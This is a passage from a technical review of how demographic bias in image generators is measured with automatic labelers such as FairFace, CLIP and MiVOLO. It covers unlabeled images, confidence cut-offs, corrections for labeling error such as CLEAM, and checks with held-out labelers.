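DeepFace did slightly worse in the second test, even though that test had fewer categories. DeepFace can still output "Middle Eastern" or "Latino", and Sambandham and Schön recorded such answers as abstentions. Abstentions made up 7.5% of DeepFace's answers and 2.5% of FairFace's. CLIP never abstained because it had only four descriptions to choose from.

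They don't state whether an abstention counts as an error. If it does, DeepFace chose the wrong race for 4.8% of faces. If it doesn't, the 87.7% excludes abstentions, and DeepFace correctly labeled 81% of all faces. For FairFace, the corresponding figures are 1.8% of faces labeled with the wrong race in the first case and 93% of all faces labeled correctly in the second.

The test by Luo and colleagues also shows how much accuracy can vary among vision-language models on the same pictures.

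| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL, before fine-tuning | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned on FairFace | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

MiniCPM-V-2 was the best of the general-purpose models for race and the worst for age. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of InternVL's race errors. Many of those errors may have occurred because the model had not learned the benchmark's boundaries between categories, which fine-tuning can teach.

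Luo and colleagues also claim that the fine-tuned model surpassed human consensus in ambiguous cases. Their accuracy figures can't show this, because the human labels are the reference. Any disagreement with the annotators counts as an error, even if the model's answer is better.

### Agreement among automatic labelers

Sambandham and Schön also measured how well FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for both race and gender, which they present as an independent check on the accuracy figures.

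Sambandham and Schön's test is a weak check for neutral prompts, because different labelers can easily agree on clear-cut faces. The three labelers that Onoda and colleagues compared on neutral prompts agreed far less often, even about people whom FairFace labeled Indian. "Indian" is one of the four categories in Sambandham and Schön's test, so dropping difficult categories can't fully explain the difference in agreement.

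### Checking for the error that would matter most

An overall accuracy figure may not rule out a mistake that would undermine a particular finding. Wei and colleagues designed a check for this kind of mistake. They generated 56,000 faces with eight generators, using prompts for a person who was happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful, or with no emotion stated. FairFace's labels showed more men for the negative emotions. If FairFace tended to label angry women as men, this result could come from the labeler instead of the generators.

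Wei and colleagues therefore generated 4,000 more faces for each emotion, specifying gender, race and age in the prompt. For every emotion, FairFace's gender label matched the prompt for at least 97% of women and 100% of men, rounded to the nearest percent. FairFace confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time. Most of its age errors were between neighboring age groups.

This makes it unlikely that facial expressions alone caused the result. Labeling errors could still have contributed, because a face generated for "an angry person" may look more androgynous than one generated for "an angry woman". A few hundred human labels on the original pictures would help check for this.

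On the Chicago Face Dataset, FairFace matched 97% of people's stated genders and 90% of their stated races, after Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into "Others". On three other sets of photographs, it predicted the correct age group 73% of the time on average.

### Checking totals instead of individual labels

Some studies compare only the overall results of human and automatic labeling. Naik and Nushi, for example, report correlations between the two, apparently for each group's share across occupations.

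| Group | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Black | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Aged 18–40 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Aged 40–60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A high correlation means that the classifier and people find higher shares of women, for example, in the same occupations, but the classifier's shares can still be wrong. If people labeled 90%, 70% and 50% of the workers in three occupations White, and a classifier labeled 70%, 50% and 30% White, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every share was 20 percentage points too low.

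The 0.99 correlation for Black people needs particular caution because human raters saw no Black people in 72% of the occupations that DALL-E 2 drew, so a few occupations with many Black workers could account for most of the correlation. Accuracy for individual pictures, reported separately for each group, would be more informative.

Even a rough human count can reveal a serious error in an automatic measure, as it did for Sun and colleagues. Their main method uses CLIP's vectors, rather than labels for each person, to measure whether videos of an occupation are more similar to videos of men or of women. They express the difference in standard deviations and call anything above 0.8 large. The result for doctors was −0.04, which suggests no association with either gender, but human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos.

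Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to clothing and other details that go with the job. When they compared the doctor videos with videos of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", which kept the job the same, the difference rose above 0.8. Without the human count, the original score would have made Sora look balanced.

People can also judge diversity without assigning labels. Sambandham and Schön showed 65 raters pairs of pictures, one from their new method and one from another method or the unmodified generator, and asked which picture showed a more diverse group of people. The raters chose the new method about 90% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. This confirms that the gain in diversity within a picture is visible to people and doesn't depend on FairFace's categories. Measuring how often a generator draws each group over thousands of pictures still requires labels.

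## What happens to images that cannot be labeled?

Accuracy figures mostly cover images that received a label. Benchmark designers also have to decide how to handle unlabeled images, and that decision can change the bias score more than a few wrong labels would.

### Why a picture gets no label

Unlabeled pictures are mostly of these kinds, and Lyu and colleagues give examples of the first three:

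- Nobody is in the picture, as in one result for a person "who is loyal".
- The face isn't visible. A prompt for someone ambitious produced a person seen from behind.
- Several people appear and none is clearly the subject, as in one picture of a cleaner.
- One person is clearly visible, but looks ambiguous for the attribute being measured.

A picture can also drop out because the labeler's answer isn't one of the categories, as with the abstentions that Sambandham and Schön recorded. If the generator refuses the request, as Nano Banana 2 sometimes did in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, there is no picture to label.

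How often this happens depends heavily on the prompt. Wei and colleagues published the share of images in which their face detector found no face, for each of eight generators and seven prompts. The table shows their results for three of the generators.

| Generator | No emotion stated | Happy | Sad | Fearful | All seven prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
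| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 29.1% | 6.7% |

Several generators tended to draw fearful people with both hands over their faces. Nearly a third of Wan2.1's fearful people went unlabeled, compared with 6.7% overall.

### Force a label, discard the picture or count it separately

Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of lawyers. Human raters label 60 as men and 20 as women, and can't label the other 20. The difference score depends on how the benchmark treats those 20 pictures.

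| Treatment of the unclear pictures | Men / women counted | Difference score |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 60 / 20 | 0.50 |
| Force a label, split evenly | 70 / 30 | 0.40 |
| Force a label, all men | 80 / 20 | 0.60 |
| Force a label, all women | 60 / 40 | 0.20 |
| Use a confidence cut-off that also drops 6 men and 10 women | 54 / 10 | 0.69 |

An even split is what random guesses would produce, and it makes the generator look fairer than its clear pictures suggest.

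The all-men and all-women rows give the limits. If every unclear picture does show a man or a woman, the score for all 100 pictures must lie between 0.20 and 0.60. The cut-off gives 0.69, which is outside this range because the cut-off also discards half of the clear women but only a tenth of the clear men.

A benchmark can instead report unclear pictures as their own category, as *IMPLICIT-Bench* does with its "neither" answers. Publishing 60%, 20% and 20% lets readers calculate every row above except the last. But the third category shouldn't go into the score. Normalized entropy for the lawyers is 0.81 with two categories and 0.87 with "unclear" as a third, so including it would raise the generator's score for drawing people from behind.

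Some procedures fall between these options. Luo and colleagues ask BiasIG's labeler again after an "unknown", which makes a label more likely. If a labeler has a 70% chance of answering "unknown" about an ambiguous face each time, two attempts will produce a label about half the time.

Wei and colleagues replaced each discarded picture with a new one until every prompt had 1,000 usable faces per generator. This keeps the samples the same size but doesn't remove the selection bias. If fearful women cover their faces more often than fearful men, the replacements will still contain too few women.

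The share of men among all the people drawn could lie anywhere in a range as wide as the share of pictures that go unlabeled. For Wan2.1's pictures of fearful people, that range is 29 percentage points. Wei and colleagues found that fear shifted the output toward men across the generators they tested. For six of the eight, the range is under 6 points, so unlabeled pictures are a much smaller concern for those generators.

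### Pictures of several people

A picture of several people can still be labeled. Onoda and colleagues label the largest face, while Seshadri and colleagues discard any picture that doesn't show exactly one face. Sambandham and Schön count every face they detect because they wanted to measure diversity within groups.

Counting every face keeps more of the data, but a missed face can distort the result for a picture that seems fully labeled. Sambandham and Schön calculate the entropy of the race and gender combinations in each picture. They divide it by the logarithm of the number of detected faces or the number of possible combinations (eight), whichever is smaller. A picture of two White women and a Black man scores 0.58. The score rises to 1 if the detector misses one of the women and falls to 0 if it misses the man.

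### Seven labelers on 6,000 pictures

Lyu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on unlabeled images. They had people label all 6,000 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, then ran seven automatic labelers on the same pictures.

Three of the researchers first agreed on labeling rules using 150 randomly chosen pictures. Two annotators then labeled the full set independently, with a kappa of 0.86, and discussed their disagreements. Pictures they still disagreed on counted as unusable. The unusable share was 18.30% for SDXL, 11.95% for Dreamlike and 7.20% for SD3, an average of 12.48%.

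SDXL was the most biased according to the human labels, with an average difference score of 0.752, followed by SD3 at 0.730 and Dreamlike at 0.631. Of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator, 31.7% gave only men and 2% gave equal numbers of men and women. If gender were decided by coin flip, about 18% would split their 20 pictures evenly. Professions were the most skewed type of prompt for SDXL and SD3, and 14 of the 40 professions produced a single gender from all three generators. The generators didn't always favor the same gender. SD3 drew only men as lawyers, while about 90% of Dreamlike's lawyers were women.

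The seven labelers are plain CLIP, two variants of CLIP, BLIP-2, FairFace, MiVOLO and the commercial service Face++. One CLIP variant applies the 90% cut-off that Seshadri and colleagues introduced, and the other adds Bansal and colleagues' description of a person "with an uncertain gender". The last row of the table shows CLIP-Enhance, which Lyu and colleagues designed after seeing the other results. Accuracy is calculated only on the clear pictures that a labeler kept, and the deviations are percentages of the score from human labels.

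| Labeler | Clear pictures kept | Unusable pictures removed | Accuracy | Score deviation: SDXL, SD3, Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 95.45% | −8.78%, −3.97%, −4.91% |
| CLIP, 90% cut-off | 19.06% | 98.13% | 98.20% | +9.04%, +8.77%, +26.95% |
| CLIP, "uncertain" description | 66.20% | 45.13% | 78.28% | +8.11%, +4.66%, +13.80% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.70% | 38.32% | 96.56% | +5.85%, +3.42%, +4.91% |
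| Face++ | 97.94% | 71.24% | 91.58% | +2.13%, no result, −5.87% |
| MiVOLO | 98.90% | 14.95% | 94.01% | +0.93%, −1.92%, −2.85% |
| FairFace | 98.44% | 71.56% | 95.80% | +1.46%, −0.55%, −5.55% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.54% | 82.91% | 97.13% | +0.53%, −1.23%, −0.47% |

Plain CLIP, which labels every picture, gives scores that are too low for all three generators. The error is largest for SDXL, which has the most unusable pictures, and smallest for SD3, which has the fewest. Three generators are too few to establish a trend, but this is the pattern to expect if forced labels pull the score toward balance.

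### How a 98% accurate labeler gets the ranking wrong

CLIP with the 90% cut-off has the highest accuracy in the table but the worst scores. It removes nearly all the unusable pictures, along with four out of five clear ones. It gives Dreamlike a score of about 0.80 instead of 0.631, which moves Dreamlike from the least biased of the three models to the second most biased, just above SD3's 0.794.

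The published accuracies suggest that the cut-off discards women and men at about the same rate, unlike in the lawyer example. A labeler's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy for men and for women, weighted by how many of each it kept, so these three figures give the share of women among the kept pictures. At the 90% cut-off, where accuracy is 99.72% for men and 94.27% for women, that share is about 28%, almost the same as the 27% among all clear pictures.

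The more likely cause is that too few pictures remain for each prompt. The cut-off leaves about 1,000 clear pictures for 300 combinations of prompt and generator, or roughly three each. An unbiased generator would have an average difference score of 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.50 with three. A prompt that produces only men scores 1 however many pictures there are, so small samples inflate the score most for generators whose prompts produce a more even mix of men and women. This would explain why Dreamlike, which has the lowest true score, has by far the largest error.

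The cut-off may have discarded fewer pictures in the original study by Seshadri and colleagues, since the number that pass depends on the descriptions and on CLIP's scale factor. But their 98% agreement with human raters can't show whether discarding pictures affected the results.

BLIP-2 does seem to lose a larger share of women than of men. It keeps 64% of the clear pictures and 62% of the unusable ones, so whether it gives an answer has little to do with whether a person can see the gender. By the same calculation, women make up about 22% of the pictures it keeps. It must therefore have kept around half of the clear pictures of women and 69% of those of men, which would help explain why its scores are too high for all three generators.

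Adding an "uncertain" description to CLIP fails in a different way. Among the clear pictures that this variant keeps, it labels only 37% of women correctly, compared with 90% for plain CLIP. At that error rate, a benchmark would count most pictures in an all-women set as men and wrongly report a lean toward men. The variant's scores for individual prompts are furthest off for Dreamlike, the model that generates the most women.

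### Why MiVOLO is close overall but not for each prompt

MiVOLO's scores differ from the human scores by 1.9% on average, the smallest difference among the seven existing labelers, partly because its errors cancel out. It keeps 85% of the unusable pictures, and it labels 81% of women correctly, compared with 99% of men.

Lyu and colleagues also compared the automatic and human versions of each prompt's signed difference score and averaged the gaps across prompts. The next table shows these results averaged across the generators.

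| Labeler | Average error in the overall score | Average error per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 1.9% | 0.147 |
| FairFace | 2.5% | 0.084 |
| CLIP | 5.9% | 0.128 |
| CLIP, 90% cut-off | 14.9% | 0.491 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 0.7% | 0.062 |

By this measure, MiVOLO does worse than plain CLIP. A made-up case shows how that can happen. Three prompts each give 15 men and 5 women, and a fourth gives 5 men and 15 women, so all four have a difference score of 0.5. If a labeler mistakes one woman in five for a man, the first three prompts become 16 to 4 and score 0.6, while the fourth becomes 8 to 12 and scores 0.2. The average score is still 0.5, but the scores for individual prompts are off by an average of 0.15.

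The proportions are realistic, because about three quarters of the combinations in the study leaned toward men. A labeler that mistakes women for men raises the score where men are the majority and lowers it where women are. Such a labeler might be adequate for a benchmark that only ranks generators, but not for one that makes claims about particular occupations, such as nurses or lawyers.

### Face detection followed by CLIP

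CLIP-Enhance uses separate tools to decide whether a picture is usable and to label it:

1. The face detector that FairFace uses removes pictures without a visible face.
2. YOLOv8 draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest, the software discards the picture.
3. The software crops the picture to the main person.
4. CLIP labels the crop as male or female.

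The size rule keeps a portrait with small figures in the background but removes a picture of two people side by side, even when both are women and their gender is no harder to see than one woman's.

CLIP-Enhance gives the best scores for SDXL and Dreamlike, though FairFace is slightly closer for SD3. The gain in filtering is modest in absolute terms, with FairFace letting through about 213 unusable pictures out of 6,000 and CLIP-Enhance about 128. Lyu and colleagues designed CLIP-Enhance after studying errors on these same pictures, so its lead could shrink on new ones. The two annotators also disagreed on some pictures at first, so a difference of one percent between labelers doesn't mean much.

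The definition of "unusable" also favors face detection, because the annotation rules list a hidden face as a reason to mark a picture unusable, and a face detector checks whether a face is visible. MiVOLO can use the body instead, so it may label a person seen from behind the way most viewers would and still lose credit for keeping the picture.

### How far the results apply

The study covers three open generators from 2024 or earlier. SD3, the newest, had the fewest unusable pictures, so current generators may produce fewer still, at least for simple prompts. A generator with few unusable pictures overall can still produce many for one prompt, as happened with the fearful faces.

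The labelers and scores use only two categories, men and women, though the annotators could also choose "other". The study doesn't cover race or age. The share of unlabeled images could be larger for those attributes, because a blurred face may be clear enough to show gender but not race.

### What a benchmark should report

A single overall drop rate isn't enough, because it can hide a prompt that lost a third of its images. The table of rejection rates from Wei and colleagues is a good model. A benchmark could improve on it by also giving the reason each image was dropped, since the generator has failed if it produces an empty taxi but not if it produces an androgynous face.

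Drop rates also matter when researchers compare ways of reducing bias. Onoda and colleagues, who used FairFace's race labels, report them for each method they tested. One method, which trains the generator by rewarding each picture on its own, raised the Fairness Score (where 1 means equal shares) from 0.49 to 0.52, but it also raised the share of pictures without a detected face from 4.4% to 10.7%. If all the missing faces were White, the score would be 0.48 before training and 0.46 after, so the small gain might not be real. Their own method reached 0.77 with 1.4% of faces missing, too few to erase the gain whatever their race.

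A benchmark can't easily report which groups its discarded pictures belong to, because it has no labels for them. This matters when some groups are harder to label than others, since their pictures are discarded more often. As a check, Onoda and colleagues recalculated their scores using only the pictures on which three labelers agreed. The unmodified generator's score fell from 0.49 with FairFace's labels to 0.28. The labelers rarely agree on people whom FairFace labels Indian or Latino, so requiring agreement removes much of the diversity that FairFace had counted. The trained generator scored 0.70 by the same method, which still supports their claim of improvement. But 0.28 would be a poor estimate of how biased the original generator is.

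Researchers can estimate drop rates by group from pictures whose groups they already know. In the FairFace photographs that Onoda and colleagues used for testing, the detector missed 26 of 500 White faces (5.2%) and 129 of 2,000 others (6.5%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Researchers can run the same test on generated pictures by using prompts that name a group. People can also label a random sample of the discarded pictures, which would show whether a cut-off removes women more often than men, even if nobody can label some of them.

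## How do wrong labels change the bias score, and can it be corrected?

Pictures with wrong labels are still counted, and the errors don't always cancel out. Their effect on a bias score depends on how accurately the labeler identifies each group and how often the generator draws that group. A researcher who knows the labeler's accuracy for each group can use simple algebra to estimate what share of the pictures human raters would assign to each group.

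### Two categories

Let p be the true share of women in the pictures, a the share of women whom the labeler labels correctly, and b the same figure for men. The pictures labeled "woman" are the correctly labeled women plus the mislabeled men, so the measured share of women is

q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

A labeler with a = 0.883 and b = 0.987 labels 88.3% of women and 98.7% of men correctly. If 27% of the pictures showed women, as in the clear pictures that Lyu and colleagues collected, it would be about 96% accurate overall. But if a generator produced equal numbers of women and men, the benchmark would report 44.8% women (0.5 × 0.883 + 0.5 × 0.013 = 0.448) and a difference score of 0.10 instead of 0.

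The signed difference score, which is the share of men minus the share of women, separates two effects. If its true value is d, the measured value is

(b − a) + (a + b − 1)d

The term b − a shifts the score toward the group the labeler recognizes better, here by 0.104 toward men. The factor a + b − 1 shrinks real differences, here to 87% of their size. The table shows the two effects combined and gives the difference scores as absolute values.

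| True share of women | Measured share of women | True difference score | Measured difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 18.7% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 44.8% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 56% | 50.0% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 70.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 88.3% | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A generator that draws 80% women looks much less biased than one that draws 80% men, although their true scores are equal. Near balance, the labeling errors can reverse a ranking. A generator that draws 56% women gets a perfect score and ranks above one that draws 50%.

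If the labeler is equally accurate for both groups, its errors shrink the score but don't shift it. At 97% accuracy for each group, every score comes out 6% too low. A single overall accuracy figure doesn't show how far a score is off, because accuracy can differ between the groups. DeepFace's gender labels were 95.7% accurate overall, but the precision and recall that Sambandham and Schön published imply that it correctly labeled 98.8% of one gender and about 92.7% of the other. With those rates, a balanced generator would score about 0.06 instead of 0.

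### Solving for the true share

Rearranging the first formula gives the correction:

p = (q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For the balanced generator, the formula gives (0.448 − 0.013) / 0.87 = 0.5. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction applies only to the total, so a mislabeled picture keeps its wrong label.

The formula fails when a + b = 1, because the labeler then answers "woman" equally often for women and men, so its labels contain no information about gender. Even when a + b is far from 1, the correction increases random variation in the measured share (by about 15% in this example) because it divides by a number below 1.

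The correction can also produce impossible shares when samples are small. If the labeler marks all 20 pictures for a prompt as men, the corrected share of women is −1.5%, which a researcher would have to round up to zero. A benchmark that averages over prompts should correct each prompt's share before computing the difference score, so it will often produce impossible shares. The correction works better on large pooled counts.

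### CLEAM

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung applied this idea to image generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023). Earlier researchers had assumed that a highly accurate classifier would measure bias accurately. To test that assumption, Teo and colleagues collected human labels for about 9,000 faces each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which generate faces without a text prompt, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled gender in all three sets and black hair in the first two.

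Their method is called CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. It has four steps:

1. The researcher measures the classifier's accuracy for each category on pictures with known labels.
2. The classifier labels many batches of generated pictures. Teo and colleagues used 30 batches of 400.
3. The average share over the batches goes into the correction formula.
4. The variation between batches gives a 95% confidence interval for the measured share, and the formula converts both ends of it.

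The next table compares the share of women before and after correction. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are image classifiers.

| Generator | Labeler | Human labels | Uncorrected | CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleSwin | ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| StyleSwin | VGG-16 | 65.6% | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
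| Stable Diffusion, "one person" | CLIP | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a human being" | CLIP | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

VGG-16 labeled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men correctly. Using VGG-16's labels, StyleGAN2 has a difference score of 0.06 and looks almost balanced, but using human labels, the score is 0.28. Correcting for the labeling errors changes the VGG-16 score from 0.06 to 0.27.

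Teo and colleagues report errors relative to the true share, which can make them sound large. The 9.14% error for the prompt "an individual" is a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion, the choice between "an individual" and "a person" in the prompt affects the bias score far more than CLIP's mistakes do.

Generating more pictures doesn't remove this kind of error. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. For StyleGAN2 and ResNet-18, the uncorrected 95% interval runs from 60.2% to 61.8%, which excludes the 64.2% from human labels. CLEAM's interval, from 62.9% to 64.6%, includes it.

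CLEAM's intervals still seem too narrow. Across the 16 published combinations of face generator, attribute and classifier, the interval contains the figure from human labels 11 times, when a 95% interval should do so about 15 times. A likely reason is that CLEAM treats the classifier's accuracy as known exactly, although it is estimated from a finite set of test pictures.

The supplement to *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* includes a harder test with photographs of celebrities. Teo and colleagues built sets with known shares of two age categories, for which their classifier was only 74.9% and 85.2% accurate. When one category made up 90% of a set, its measured share was 69.0% before correction and 90.5% after.

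Teo and colleagues also compared CLEAM with black-box shift estimation (BBSE), an earlier method for estimating group shares from a classifier's errors. For gender in StyleGAN2's pictures, BBSE reduced the relative error from 4.98% to 3.38%, while CLEAM reduced it to 0.62%. This comparison is hard to interpret because BBSE solves essentially the same equation and should give almost the same answer. The difference may arise because they put BBSE's weights into their own formula in place of the accuracies.

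These results led Teo and colleagues to question earlier work on reducing bias. Three methods had reported relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the lowest error the researchers found in a comparable setup (4.98%). Their warning is fair, but it doesn't prove that the improvements were false. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates before and after, the shift those errors cause cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other, and the measured change is slightly smaller than the real one. However, a slight change in the error rates could produce improvements this small.

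Correction hasn't become standard practice. Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in *HoloFair* but compute their scores from uncorrected labels, as do Onoda and colleagues.

### Several categories

With more than two categories, the correction uses a whole confusion matrix. Let M_ij be the share of people in group j who receive label i. The measured shares q and the true shares p are now lists with one number per group, and

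q = M p, so p = M⁻¹ q

Teo and colleagues describe this extension but didn't test it, because they lacked a large enough labeled dataset. The following error rates are made up.

| Label given | White people | Latino people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 40% | 2% |
| Latino | 28% | 55% | 3% |
| Black | 2% | 5% | 95% |

If a generator draws 70% White, 10% Latino and 20% Black people, the labeler would report 53%, 26% and 21%, so the Latino share would look more than twice as large as it is. Inverting the matrix recovers the true shares exactly if every rate in it is exact.

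Researchers have to estimate these rates from a test set. With 250 White faces in the set, the 28% could easily come out as 25% or 31%. The corrected Latino share would be 17% with the first estimate and 2% with the second. The Black share would stay close to 20% in both cases, because the labeler rarely confuses Black people with the other two groups. The correction is therefore least reliable for the groups that the labeler often confuses, which are also the groups that need it most. CLIP confuses White with Latino faces more often than the labeler in this example does, so correcting its race shares would take a large test set.

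The number of error rates also grows quickly as categories are added. Seven race categories need 42, and each must be estimated from enough test faces to be reliable. If a benchmark has dropped or merged a category, its confusion matrix may have no separate column for the people in it, even though their pictures still affect the counts.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction is valid only if the error rates hold for the generator and prompts being measured. Teo and colleagues checked this for gender. ResNet-18 correctly labeled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in real photographs, and 94.0% and 98.4% in StyleGAN2's pictures. CLIP's rates on celebrity photographs were within about two percentage points of its rates on Stable Diffusion's pictures.

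These conditions were favorable because StyleGAN2 and the ResNet-18 classifier were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, and every Stable Diffusion prompt was for a face. But for race labels, the FairFace classifier did much better on generated pictures than on real photographs in tests by Chen and colleagues, so applying its error rates from photographs to generated pictures would overcorrect badly.

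The labeler's error rates also depend on the prompt, so rates measured on clear portraits don't apply to pictures of surgeons in masks. The mix of people can change the rates too, even when the labeler stays the same. The FairFace classifier is less accurate for East Asian men than for other men, so its accuracy for men would fall if a generator drew more East Asian men. If a benchmark discards pictures that are hard to label, the error rates have to come from pictures that passed the same filter.

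The safest source of error rates is a random sample of the benchmark's own pictures with human labels. The sample's size limits how precise the correction can be. If researchers estimate the 88.3% accuracy for women from 100 pictures of women, the uncertainty in that rate alone means the corrected share for the balanced generator could be anywhere from 47% to 54%. With 1,000 pictures, the range narrows to 49% to 51%. Researchers who can't label that many could at least repeat the calculation with a range of plausible error rates and report whether their conclusion still holds.

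### Three labelers on 3,200 pictures

When the labelers' error rates are unknown, using several labelers shows how much the score depends on which one is used. Onoda and colleagues did this for their training method, MultiMaxPO. They generated 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations and labeled race with CLIP, the FairFace classifier and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Qwen2.5-VL answered a separate yes/no question about each of the five races, and the race with the strongest "yes" became the label.

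The table gives Fairness Scores, where 1 means equal shares. All the methods start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. FairImagen and Weak Guidance change how it generates pictures without retraining it.

| Method | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Training that rewards each picture on its own | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| FairImagen | 0.446 | 0.320 | 0.516 |
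| Training that rewards pictures of rarer groups | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

The scores in the first row all describe the same pictures, except that FairFace's score excludes the few without a detected face. For the groups to have equal shares, 40% of the people would have to belong to a different group according to FairFace, 46% according to CLIP and 57% according to Qwen2.5-VL. A reader who compared scores across labelers could also conclude that the unmodified generator (0.494 with FairFace) was fairer than the one trained to favor rarer groups (0.385 with Qwen2.5-VL).

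Pairs of labelers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37 to 0.45 on these pictures, and they disagreed mostly about people whom FairFace labeled Indian or Latino. After MultiMaxPO training, kappa rose to between 0.49 and 0.56. Onoda and colleagues take this as a sign that training didn't make the labelers disagree more. Part of the rise may come from the wider mix of groups. Labelers agree less often by chance once White people are no longer in most of the pictures, and this raises kappa even if the labelers agree overall just as often.

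The choice of labeler affects the scores much more than the comparison between methods. With all three labelers, MultiMaxPO ranks first, Weak Guidance second and the training that favors rarer groups third. MultiMaxPO's lead over the unmodified generator is 0.24 with CLIP, 0.36 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 with FairFace. The 95% intervals for these gains, which account for the choice of prompts, all lie above zero. It is therefore fairly certain that MultiMaxPO improves on the unmodified generator, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

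FLUX.1-dev follows the same pattern. MultiMaxPO raises its score by 0.14 with CLIP, 0.17 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 with FairFace. Training can also lower the score with all three labelers. When the goal was gender balance, rewarding pictures of the rarer gender lowered Stable Diffusion's scores from 0.986, 0.994 and 0.823 to 0.746, 0.756 and 0.600, in the table's order.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Rewarding each picture on its own seems to help slightly with race when CLIP or FairFace assigns the labels, but not when Qwen2.5-VL does. Even MultiMaxPO doesn't always come first. For "a candid photo" of someone at work, it scores 0.555 with CLIP's labels, behind the 0.563 for the training that favors rarer groups, but it leads by 0.08 to 0.09 with the other two labelers. These were single training runs, so the small gap with CLIP may be due to chance.

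### When the labeler also trains the generator

A comparison between generators is less reliable if one of them was trained on scores from the labeler used to evaluate it. Training makes that generator produce more of whatever the labeler scores highly, including some images it mislabels. For example, CLIP confuses White and Latino faces, so training on its scores could reward faces that it mislabels. The measured diversity would rise, but human raters might see little change.

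This also makes the correction formula fail. Error rates measured before training no longer apply, because training may have made the kind of picture that gets mislabeled more common.

Researchers can test for this by scoring the pictures with a held-out labeler, one not used in training. Onoda and colleagues used CLIP for the reward and held out FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL. The gain was larger when measured with either held-out labeler than with CLIP. If the generator had mainly learned to exploit CLIP's mistakes, the gain should have been largest when measured with CLIP.

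Onoda and colleagues' results also show what the start of such a problem could look like. MultiMaxPO compares the pictures for a prompt in sets of k and, for each race, rewards the picture that CLIP scores highest. They trained one generator for each of several values of k.

| Labeler | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.440 | 0.575 | 0.664 | 0.683 | 0.703 |
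| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.275 | 0.571 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.629 |
| FairFace | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.759 |

Up to k = 5, all three scores rise. Beyond that, CLIP's score keeps rising while the other two level off or fall slightly. The falls are small enough to be due to chance, but CLIP's extra gain clearly doesn't appear with the other two labelers. Someone who had only CLIP's labels would choose k = 13 and report that gain as progress. Onoda and colleagues sensibly use k = 5.

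Held-out labelers may share mistakes with the training labeler. Here, the reward already partly reflects how FairFace represents each race, because FairFace photographs guided the choice of CLIP's descriptions. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that training can over-optimize a fixed reward, and they leave human evaluation to future work. Human ratings of a few hundred pictures generated before and after training would be a stronger test than a fourth automatic labeler.

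Chen and colleagues used their SpaFreq classifier both to train generators and to score them. Their training method, Fair-GRPO, generates 20 pictures for a prompt, labels them with SpaFreq and gives higher rewards to pictures from rarer categories. If SpaFreq labels 15 as men and 5 as women, each picture labeled as a woman gets a reward of ln(15/5), or about 1.1, and each picture labeled as a man gets −1.1. After this training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall HoloFair score rose from 0.521 to 0.677. That score combines results for neutral prompts and for descriptions such as "an aggressive person".

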